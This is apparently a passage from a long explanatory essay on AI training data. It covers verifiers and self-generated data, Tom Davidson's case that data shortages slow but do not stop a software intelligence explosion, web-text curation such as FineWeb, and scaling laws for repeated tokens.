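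Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replaces the tree search with a team made up of a person and copies of a model. If the question is whether a new contract changes who pays for repairs, the person splits it up, has one copy find the clause in the old contract and another find it in the new one, and combines their answers. This step is called amplification because the team can answer harder questions than one copy could. In the distillation step, the developer trains a new model to give the team's answers directly. Copies of that model then join the next team.

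Christiano wanted to keep AI systems under human guidance as they became more capable, and saving data was at most a side effect. The scheme matters here because it has no verifier. All of the improvement comes from using more computation on each question, so the questions must split into manageable parts. Without a verifier, an error in one part can pass unnoticed into the next model. Early tests in 2018 covered only small algorithmic problems, with a program standing in for the person.

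### Can a model learn anything new from its own output?

The obvious objection to self-generated data holds for unfiltered output, which comes entirely from what is already in the model, so training on it cannot add anything. A model that imitates its own output can at best match itself, so on average the training doesn't change it. In practice it may make the model worse, because any finite sample leaves out some of the rarer things the model could have written.

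A verifier changes the data. If it accepts a fraction a of the attempts, the accepted ones follow a different distribution from the model's usual output, and the standard measure of the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{a}\ \text{bits}$$

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a verifier accepts 10 percent of a model's solutions, it adds about 3.3 bits of information with each one it accepts, enough to single out one option in ten. A verifier that accepts every solution adds no information.

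That information often comes from people, who wrote STaR's answer key and write many of the tests for code. But one test suite can grade a million attempts, while an expert's demonstration provides only one example. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual shift of human effort from judging individual answers to building reusable graders. Human expertise could remain scarce after such a shift, but each hour of it would produce far more training data.

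Information can also come from the world. If a model's training data doesn't settle whether a new alloy cracks under load, finding out requires an experiment, no matter how long the model reasons. Self-generated data helps with this kind of gap in coverage only if the model can act and observe the result.

Computation is a less obvious source, because it only works out what is already implied. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so in the strict sense of information theory, AlphaGo Zero's millions of games added no information to the rules. But nobody can find the best move just by reading the rules, and after three days of computation the program could find moves that beat its champion predecessor. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics settle which theorems follow long before anyone has a proof. The objection counts everything that follows from what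 a model contains as knowledge, but in practice a model can use only what it can work out in the time available.

Training a model on its own answers is riskier when nothing checks them. A developer might have a model answer each question 50 times and train it on the most common answer. This removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. But if the model makes the same mistake on a question 60 percent of the time, the most common answer will usually be that mistake, and training will make it more frequent.

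The evidence favours the objection when a model has no check, no contact with the world and no useful way to apply more computation. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest with formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, and weakest when a model assesses itself. They cite an influential result by Huang and colleagues that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In another study they describe, nine models revised their own translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved style and fluency much more than accuracy, and made the text more like what the revising model would have written anyway. The survey's ranking is only suggestive, because it comes from sorting papers that tested different things and not from a controlled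 comparison.

### What the method needs

The verifier has to be sound, and increasingly so as problems get harder. If a model is right with probability p and the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of incorrect answers, but never rejects a correct one, the share of accepted answers that are correct is:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

When 10 percent of the model's answers are correct (p) and the verifier accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones (f), 92 percent of the training set is correct. On harder problems, where p is 0.1 percent, the same verifier produces a training set that is only 9 percent correct. A verifier that judges answers reliably can also let bad reasoning through. STaR's commonsense questions had five options, so a random guess was right a fifth of the time, and some poor reasoning passed the filter because it happened to reach the correct option.

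The model also needs some initial success. Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on simple addition. A model that averages 10 percent may solve the same tenth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, in which case 50 attempts at each problem will give it no new solutions. Hints and easier problems are two remedies. Without hints, GPT-J learned to add numbers of one length only once it was good at adding slightly shorter ones. AlphaGo Zero never had this difficulty because every game it played against itself had a winner, even when it was a beginner.

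Finally, the attempts have to vary. Fifty copies of the same wrong answer are no better than one, and the 99.5 percent figure depends on independent attempts. Filtering can itself reduce variety. In 50 tries, a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time supplies about 45 correct solutions, while one that it solves 1 percent of the time usually supplies at most one. Without a cap on solutions per problem, the training set fills up with what the model can already do. The AlphaGo Zero team added random noise to the search so that the program would try moves it otherwise ignored. Bad moves did little harm because the search could reject them. When Zelikman and colleagues made GPT-J's reasoning more random, it reached more correct answers by faulty reasoning, and the models trained on the results got worse. Their filter checked only the final answer, so it kept lucky mistakes along with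 valid new methods.

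## The case that a data shortage slows progress but does not stop it

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, accepts much of the argument for a human limit but still expects very fast progress. In his September 2026 Forethought essay, he looked for a data shortage serious enough to prevent a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without new chips or data centres. He concluded that shortages would slow this process, but that progress would still accelerate.

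### Three phases

Davidson expects developers to keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research, meaning that a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. He then expects the software explosion, followed by a last phase in which AI spreads through the economy and learns the details of thousands of jobs.

A data shortage could significantly delay the start of an intelligence explosion. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from pretraining, although RL kept overall progress going in 2025. For AI research, developers have plenty of code but probably lack enough records of research taste, such as how someone decided which experiment was worth running. If skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments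 for most parts of the job.

More recent evidence makes a long delay here look less likely. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that, taken at face value, the assessment showed a much larger effect than he had expected. He added that better coding might explain some of the speed-up, and coding is the part of the work with the most data.

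Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during the explosion. Better software achieves the same ability with less computation and less data, and researchers can use one dataset in many experiments. He is more concerned about quality and coverage, because the goal will be models that go beyond anything people have written or demonstrated.

### Above the human-quality ceiling

Filtering the web and paying experts use existing human skill to raise the quality of data towards the human-quality ceiling. Turning a real program into an exercise does the same, because engineers have already built a working version.

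Beyond the level of human experts, there is no existing data to train on, so AI systems have to create better data. A model can spend a long time on one problem and then train on its answer, as in Christiano's amplification scheme. It can also design harder exercises, such as writing software better than any that exists. Both methods use a lot of computation, which is scarce in a software explosion because the supply of chips hardly grows.

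People can already help models past the ceiling by setting tasks that they can check but not solve. A successful attempt then shows more skill than any human demonstration could. Davidson therefore expects quality to keep improving above the ceiling, but with more effort, so progress would slow once, as models pass it. He adds that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small, but he offers no measurements.

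The slowdown may also be more gradual. If each improvement gets harder as data approaches the ceiling, the historical trend already includes part of the slowdown. Progress might even accelerate more than the trend suggests once data reaches the ceiling. Davidson thinks an abrupt change is more likely, because finding good data and constructing it are such different activities.

### The paradigm tax

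Language models learn about the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of them, from the paper that introduced it and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different settings. No such material exists for a technique that an AI system invented last week, so models could be as good as human researchers at the old methods and then fall behind them again on the new ones. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

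The developer could add the inventor's write-up to the next training run, but Davidson doesn't think that would be enough. Today's models learn too little from a few documents, so they would need a large and varied collection showing the technique in use. AI systems could write one, but that would take resources that developers don't spend today. The systems could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then they would miss some of the best ideas.

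Davidson gives two reasons why this handicap would not stop progress from accelerating. In his summary, he says the handicap is about the same for each new technique, because none arrives with a body of writing about it. Later he argues that better learning methods would eventually remove the handicap by letting models master new ideas without human writing. The second argument is stronger if those methods arrive early, but he expects training to match human efficiency only late in the explosion. Until then, his case depends on the handicap staying roughly constant.

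### Does the handicap stay constant?

Suppose that three successive improvements in AI would take 12, 6 and 3 months if data were no problem. The effect of a shortage depends on how the penalty changes from one step to the next:

| Penalty on each step | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 times as long, every step | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
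| 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10.1 months |
| 2, 4 and 8 times as long | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |

A constant penalty leaves the acceleration intact, as Davidson says. Some growth in the penalty is also compatible with acceleration. If each step would otherwise take s times as long as the one before, and the penalty is multiplied by k from one step to the next, progress accelerates only when

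$$s \times k < 1$$

Here s is one half, so the penalty has to double at every step to cancel the acceleration. But if the steps would have taken 12, 11 and about 10 months, a penalty that grows by 10 percent a step is enough to cancel it. The argument therefore depends on the forecast of rapid acceleration it starts from.

The penalty would stay constant if each new level of ability needed a similar amount of extra thinking to produce its training data, relative to what models could then do. It might shrink if models learned to write better teaching material. It would grow if verifiers didn't improve as the problems got harder, because wrong answers would then make up more of the training set. It could also grow if physical experiments took up a larger share of the work. New techniques also build on one another, so by the third new design the human literature would be three designs out of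 date, and gaps in the machine-written replacement might add up.

Past data can't easily settle the matter. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test for acceleration:

$$r=\frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of inputs to AI research}}$$

In simple models with a fixed supply of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. But Forethought notes that much of the measured gain in "algorithmic" efficiency may come from better data. For example, if the measured r were 1.4 and 40 percent of the efficiency gains came from human expertise, losing those gains without replacement would lower r to 0.84, and there would be no explosion. If AI-made data replaced them with a fixed amount of extra effort, r would stay at 1.4 and every step would take longer. Davidson's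 conclusion requires something close to the second case.

He accepts a similar correction for algorithms that work better in larger training runs, which would not be possible in an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. In September he thought this could plausibly prevent an explosion, but by late November he had concluded that the effect was probably small, given how companies are likely to measure progress. He suggests that companies retrain their new algorithms with the previous year's amount of computation and publish the results. The equivalent experiment for data would be to train last year's algorithms on this year's data. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, argues for publishing such information, which AI companies hold internally.

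Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the paradigm tax together more than doubled the length of the explosion. He bases this on his own judgement rather than a measured penalty.

### Learning from less data

A better learning algorithm could remove much of the shortage. People have far higher sample efficiency than language models, meaning they learn more from each example. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest disclosed training set has 45 trillion tokens, which is 225,000 times as many.

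If an algorithm learned from data as efficiently as a person does, developers would need much less data from each profession. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in one job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. Together they would record more than 300 years of experience, far more than most people need to learn a job.

Simply making models larger won't achieve this. Under the Chinchilla formula, when a developer divides computation in the best way between model size and text, the loss from finite size is b/a times the loss from finite data. An infinitely large model would have no loss from size, so it could reach the same total with less text. The reduction is

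$$\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}=\left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28}\approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. With both exponents at 0.35, as in the later fit to other web text, the figure is about seven. Either way, a model of unlimited size trained by present methods would need tens of thousands of times as much text as a person does.

Davidson sees several ways to close the rest of the gap. Researchers might find better training algorithms, or turn a little real data into a lot of useful synthetic data. They might improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from the material in its input without changing its parameters. Models already do this with far fewer examples than training requires, though Davidson thinks they would need to store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words. Thousands of AI researchers could also search for a completely different approach.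 But he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, and says it's unclear how much the efficiency of training language models has improved so far. Patel also sees little clear progress.

Some of the gap between how much data people and models need to learn a task comes from an unfair comparison. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades seeing and moving. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a video game so that players couldn't rely on what they knew about ladders and monsters. Players then took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2.

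Prior experience probably doesn't fully explain why people need fewer examples than models. The researcher Steven Byrnes commented on the essay that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Patel adds that deaf and blind people take in much less sensory data and are just as intelligent. An educated person can also learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, while models need many examples for each new skill even after pretraining.

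Programs that play video games show that large gains in sample efficiency are possible. EfficientZero V2 learns an internal model of a game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play per game, its median score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, although it did badly at some games that require long exploration. But planning and replaying old experience take much more computation per real example. The LessWrong essay predicts that most remaining gains will also require much more computation per example. In a software explosion, they would therefore ease the data shortage but worsen the computing shortage.

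AI systems may also need to learn efficiently before they can speed up the research meant to make them efficient learners. One reader, replying under the newsletter edition of Forethought's essay, doubted that AI progress could accelerate without more computation until models were about as sample-efficient as people. The reader argued that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which means learning from only a few examples of each new idea. Davidson expects AI systems to be weak at this when the explosion starts, and to compensate with speed, numbers and constant testing. Whether they can do so for long enough to invent a system that learns from fewer examples is perhaps the least certain part of his case.

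### From digital tasks to other work

If AI researchers develop an efficient learner inside a data centre, Davidson thinks it would also work on a building site or in a law firm, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people use it for string theory. Developers could aim for the same breadth by designing an algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software or *World of Warcraft*, and on a few real jobs.

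The transformer is good evidence that a method can spread widely, but the people who tested it had images, recordings and robots to test it on. AlphaZero, another of Davidson's examples, moved only between board games with exact rules and clear winners. Reed, whose essay appeared four months before Davidson's, doubts that isolated AI researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. He also argues, in the spirit of the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until it is on sale, so no simulation can predict their response.

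This objection is stronger against a superintelligence that arrives fully trained than against one that learns quickly on the job. A good learner could launch the product and learn from how customers respond, but it would still have to wait for those responses, and mistakes would limit how quickly it could try again. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that safety and practical constraints had stretched the development of self-driving cars over decades.

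Companies may also refuse to share their data. A firm's records of how it works can be its main advantage over competitors, and AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data. Davidson expects much larger payments to persuade some firms to share. A developer could also train a model for one firm's exclusive use, so that competitors don't benefit. This would slow learning, because the developer couldn't combine data from many firms.

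Davidson also constructs an example in which bargaining fails. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the only scarce input and takes $4. The two sellers are left with at most $1 between them, less than the $2 they started with, so no pair wants to sell first. A deal among all three is also unstable, because an equal split pays $3 each and a company that holds out gets $4.

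He isn't sure how realistic this is, and he thinks that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others won't be able to resist for long. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the explosion. Hospitals, government departments and monopolies are exceptions because they can refuse for much longer without losing customers. Reed thinks the owners of such data have more power than they realise and should use it.

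## What curation and repetition can extract from human text

Developers can get more out of existing text by choosing pages more carefully or by training on the same pages several times. Both methods have worked well so far, but how much more they can add seems to depend heavily on model size, and most of the experiments used very small models.

### From web crawl to training set

A web crawl is raw page code, full of menus, adverts and cookie notices. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented every step in turning 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into a training set in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They trained more than 70 models that differed only in their data to find out which steps helped.

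The team first extracted the main text from each page's code, because Common Crawl's plain-text versions keep so much menu text that training on them produced worse models. It then used simple rules to remove adult sites, pages that a language detector didn't recognise as English, and pages with repetitive text, which left 36 trillion tokens.

The team then removed duplicates with a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and summarises them as 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If s is the share of their combined sequences that both pages contain, each number agrees with probability s, so the chance of catching the pair is:

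$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14}$$

This comes to 77 percent for pages that share three-quarters of their sequences, over 99.9 percent at nine-tenths, and only 5 percent at half.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, but this left only 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models trained on them. For one snapshot from 2013, the team compared the tenth of the text that was kept with the nine-tenths that was removed, and the removed text produced the better model. The surviving text had more adverts and lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, and a few more rules reduced the total to 15 trillion. The resulting dataset, FineWeb, must contain many pages several times, so its size greatly overstates the amount of distinct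 text.

The last step was to filter pages with a quality classifier. The team had the model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour research abstracts. They trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

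Models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens, scored 37 percent on MMLU when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 33 percent when trained on FineWeb. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57 percent and the FineWeb model 46 percent. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best open dataset took about 300 billion to reach the same score.

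The classifier behind these gains strongly favoured pages about education and history and cut back on business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting social media and much of the general web. A filter can therefore raise exam scores while creating gaps in coverage, including in some fields where developers now pay specialists for demonstrations.

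*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defined a good page differently. Its classifier learned to pick pages from examples of instructions with good responses and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain difficult things simply. Filtering and deduplication reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023 to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 percent. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, training on FineWeb-Edu gives higher scores on school-style tests such as MMLU and ARC, while training on the DataComp-LM selection gives higher scores on tests of everyday common sense. SmolLM2's training data combined the two in a 60 to 40 ratio.

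*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that most of the benefit of such classifiers comes from removing bad pages rather than finding pages like the good examples. In some cases, models trained on the filtered web beat models trained on the good examples.

### Data against algorithms

The comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen3 couldn't show how much all this has helped, but in September 2026 researchers ran a cleaner test at a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models using old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data.

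The training recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. Each covers the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and settings such as how fast it learns. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. Computing budgets were between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, the researchers tried several model sizes for each combination of recipe and collection and used the best. They scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because the loss on any one text collection would have favoured models trained on similar text.

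They measured progress in compute multipliers, meaning how many times less computation a newer recipe or dataset needs to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 per year, compounded), and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year).

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations at about a third of that budget. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, which suggests that new data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. In computing terms, the measured gain from updating both was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. That is barely more than the factor of 12.0 from data alone, and well below the factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7) expected if the data and recipe gains were independent.

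The most obvious limitation is scale. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 million times as much. The results also depend on the tests. The Pile, which includes medical papers, court opinions and computer code, scored lower than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES hardly tests those fields. And since most of the later collections are selections from Common Crawl, the factor of 12 measures how much better developers became at choosing pages from it. The experiment did not test synthetic data or data from paid experts.

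Other estimates of software progress are much higher. Epoch AI's review collects central estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. The reviewer's best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would compound to a factor of a million, although the differences between the two models' designs don't look large enough to explain a gain of that size.

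One of the two explanations the review considers is that most of the gain came from better data, an argument it credits to Beren Millidge. Some of that data came from other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation. This looks like an enormous gain in efficiency if we ignore the computation used to train the teacher, and it didn't come from choosing better human text.

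The other explanation is that some algorithms help more as training runs get bigger. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the factor was 26. If the trend held up to 10²³ operations, the factor would be over 20,000. Nearly all of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and text.

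The September experiment could not measure either change. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, and because the researchers chose the best model size for every recipe, even the 2019 recipe benefited from the 2022 Chinchilla result. The factor of 3.7 therefore includes only what algorithms added on top of the two largest known improvements. It also excludes work that keeps very large training runs from breaking down, which lets developers use more computation rather than get more from each operation.

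But the case for algorithms has a weakness too, because the factor of 20,000 comes from extrapolating results below 10¹⁸ operations across five more powers of ten. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks both explanations matter. Models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training computation, and the reviewer thinks better data explains this more easily. Curation seems to have brought small models a large gain, but the three-to-one ratio between data and algorithms probably doesn't hold for large ones.

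Who can do the curating also matters for Davidson's argument about an intelligence explosion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that much of the progress in curation came from a simple routine of changing a filter, training a small model and seeing whether it improves. Automated researchers could probably do that well, so better curation may not depend on human expertise for long, although they would still be selecting from the same human text.

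### Why large models may need less filtering

A small model can retain only some of its training text, so a page of junk displaces something useful, while a large model can retain both. Large models also need more text, and a strict filter leaves less of it, so developers have to repeat the same pages more often.

The best filter should then become looser as training runs grow, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that it does. The researchers ranked pages by their similarity to a set of target tests and looked for the best share to keep. For a version of the DataComp-LM pool that had already been through basic cleaning, the best percentage grew with the amount of computation C:

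$$F = 0.006 \times C^{0.14}$$

At 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget in the September experiment, this rule keeps the top 3 percent of pages. It keeps the top 10 percent at 10²³ and the top 33 percent at 5 × 10²⁶, though the last figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data. With another pool, the share rose faster, reaching 30 percent at 10²³. Both trends suggest that the September experiment measured the value of data at a scale where strict filtering helps an unusual amount.

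Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough computation, training on unfiltered text works best. They drew 670 million tokens at random from the unfiltered DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, for as many passes as helped. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

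They also deliberately added extra web pages with the words of each page in random order. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better than it had been without them, except at the highest dose, where it was still improving when training stopped. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that. Pages that are fluent and wrong should do more damage, because if enough of them gave Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model would presumably learn it. But for a sample of exam questions in subjects such as astronomy and medical genetics, Mohri and colleagues found that web pages supported the right answer at least ten times as often as they contradicted it.

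The small pool put the filters at a disadvantage. The strictest one kept 2.1 percent of the text, or about 14 million tokens, which any model would soon exhaust. With larger pools, models needed more training before unfiltered text gave better results. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Projecting the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw web text would overtake a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs and ten times that of the largest run they cite for 2030.

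Filtering will therefore remain worthwhile for years. Villalobos and colleagues counted 10 to 40 percent of web text as usable, but these results suggest that share should rise, enlarging the stock, as developers train larger models. Some of the text developers discard today could be used later, although learning from it takes far more computation.

### What a repeated token is worth

The standard advice on repetition comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In its best-known comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The researchers summarised their runs with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have the same value:

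$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1-e^{-R/15}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of epochs after the first. Early repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, but later ones are worth less and less. Even endless repetition would be worth at most 16 times the original text.

By this formula repetition may stop helping, but it never does harm. Real models can get worse, because after enough passes they memorise the training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

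$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{b}}+P\,R^{1.675}\left(\frac{N}{U^{0.6355}}\right)^{1.345}$$

The third term counts every repeated token as new. The fourth adds a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. In the experiments, B was 4,964, b was 0.4274 and P was 3.271 × 10⁻⁷.

Take a model with 250 million parameters that trains for eight epochs on 400 million tokens, so that R is 7. The third term is 0.430 and the penalty is 0.075, which makes 0.505. A single epoch would need 2.2 billion fresh tokens to bring the data term down to the same level. The model processed 2.8 billion repeated tokens, and they did the work of 1.8 billion fresh ones, so each was worth about 64 percent of a fresh token. The same calculation for other cases gives:

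| Epochs on 400 million tokens | Tokens processed | Worth by the 2023 formula | Worth by the 2026 law, 250 million parameters | Worth by the 2026 law, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 billion | 0.79 billion | 0.79 billion | 0.78 billion |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 1.49 billion | 1.49 billion | 1.34 billion |
| 8 | 3.2 billion | 2.64 billion | 2.20 billion | 1.36 billion |
| 16 | 6.4 billion | 4.19 billion | 1.54 billion | 0.44 billion |

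For the smaller model, the two formulas agree almost exactly up to four epochs, so the old rule of thumb still holds, but they diverge after that. The newer formula predicts that after sixteen epochs the smaller model performs about as well as it did after four, and the larger model barely better than it did after one. On runs with repeated text, the newer formula explained 99 percent of the variation in loss that Lovelace and colleagues measured, and the older formula explained 58 percent.

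The two papers also disagree about how to spend extra computation when the text is fixed. The 2023 paper recommended smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. They traced the difference to the 2023 paper's starting constants, which came from the Chinchilla experiments and fitted its own single-epoch runs poorly. With constants refitted to those runs, the old formula also favours larger models. Lovelace and colleagues then trained what each law recommended for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

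| Law | Recommended model | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million parameters | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula | 950 million parameters | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion parameters | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity is another way to state the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

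These models had very little text for their size, usually about one different token per parameter or less, whereas developers of leading models use hundreds. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, studied how that ratio changes the answer. They trained models on repeated text and on matching amounts of fresh text, so they could read the value of repetition directly from measured losses. A second epoch was worth between 87 and 102 percent of fresh text at every ratio they tried. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

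$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where D counts all the tokens in training, repeats included. This is about 5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 or 11 at 300. At 600, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek-V4, it would be about 12, though that is twice the highest ratio in the experiments.

Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With the data fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave bigger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near 4 at every size. So a bigger model needs fewer epochs only if it doesn't get more text. Reflection trained Beam on each token 1.7 times on average, which by this standard should have done very little harm.

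The average can mislead because the way developers repeat the text also matters. Going through one chunk of text several times in a row before moving to the next did far more harm than going through the whole collection again. Concentrating the repeats on a small part of the collection also did more harm than spreading them out. Repetition made models worse sooner on code than on prose. After 16 epochs, a small model trained on code from GitHub was clearly worse than it had been earlier in training, while one trained on books had not begun to get worse. This is a problem for developers, who like to repeat their best material most and want a great deal of code.

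### Learning more from the same pages

Overfitting depends partly on the training method. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a model keeps only what the text continues to reinforce. Chai and Xiong used none in their runs. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual amount cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. It made models worse when they saw each text only once, but it helped with more computation. For models trained on 250 million tokens with 10¹⁹ operations, perplexity was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual amount.

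Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. They considered the question realistic because computation for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and web text about 3 percent. When they trained on 200 million tokens and tuned the number of epochs and the model size, the loss never fell below 3.75. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43.

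Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles. They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Models that start from different random settings learn different patterns, so an ensemble captures more than any one of its members. The projected limit for large ensembles of large models was a loss of 3.17, which the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. They estimated that limit by extending curves to infinity twice. Among the models they actually trained, the ordinary method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble.

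An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as a single model. Kim and colleagues kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit by training one small model on the original text mixed with text the ensemble had written. The small model also improved when the added text came from a single model of its own size. The training added no new information about the world, so the gain came from using more computation on the same 200 million tokens.

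The methods also worked in a more practical setting, when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Much of the improvement came from smaller training batches and repeated text, which raised a single model from 30.6 to 35.8 percent on the same 4 billion tokens.

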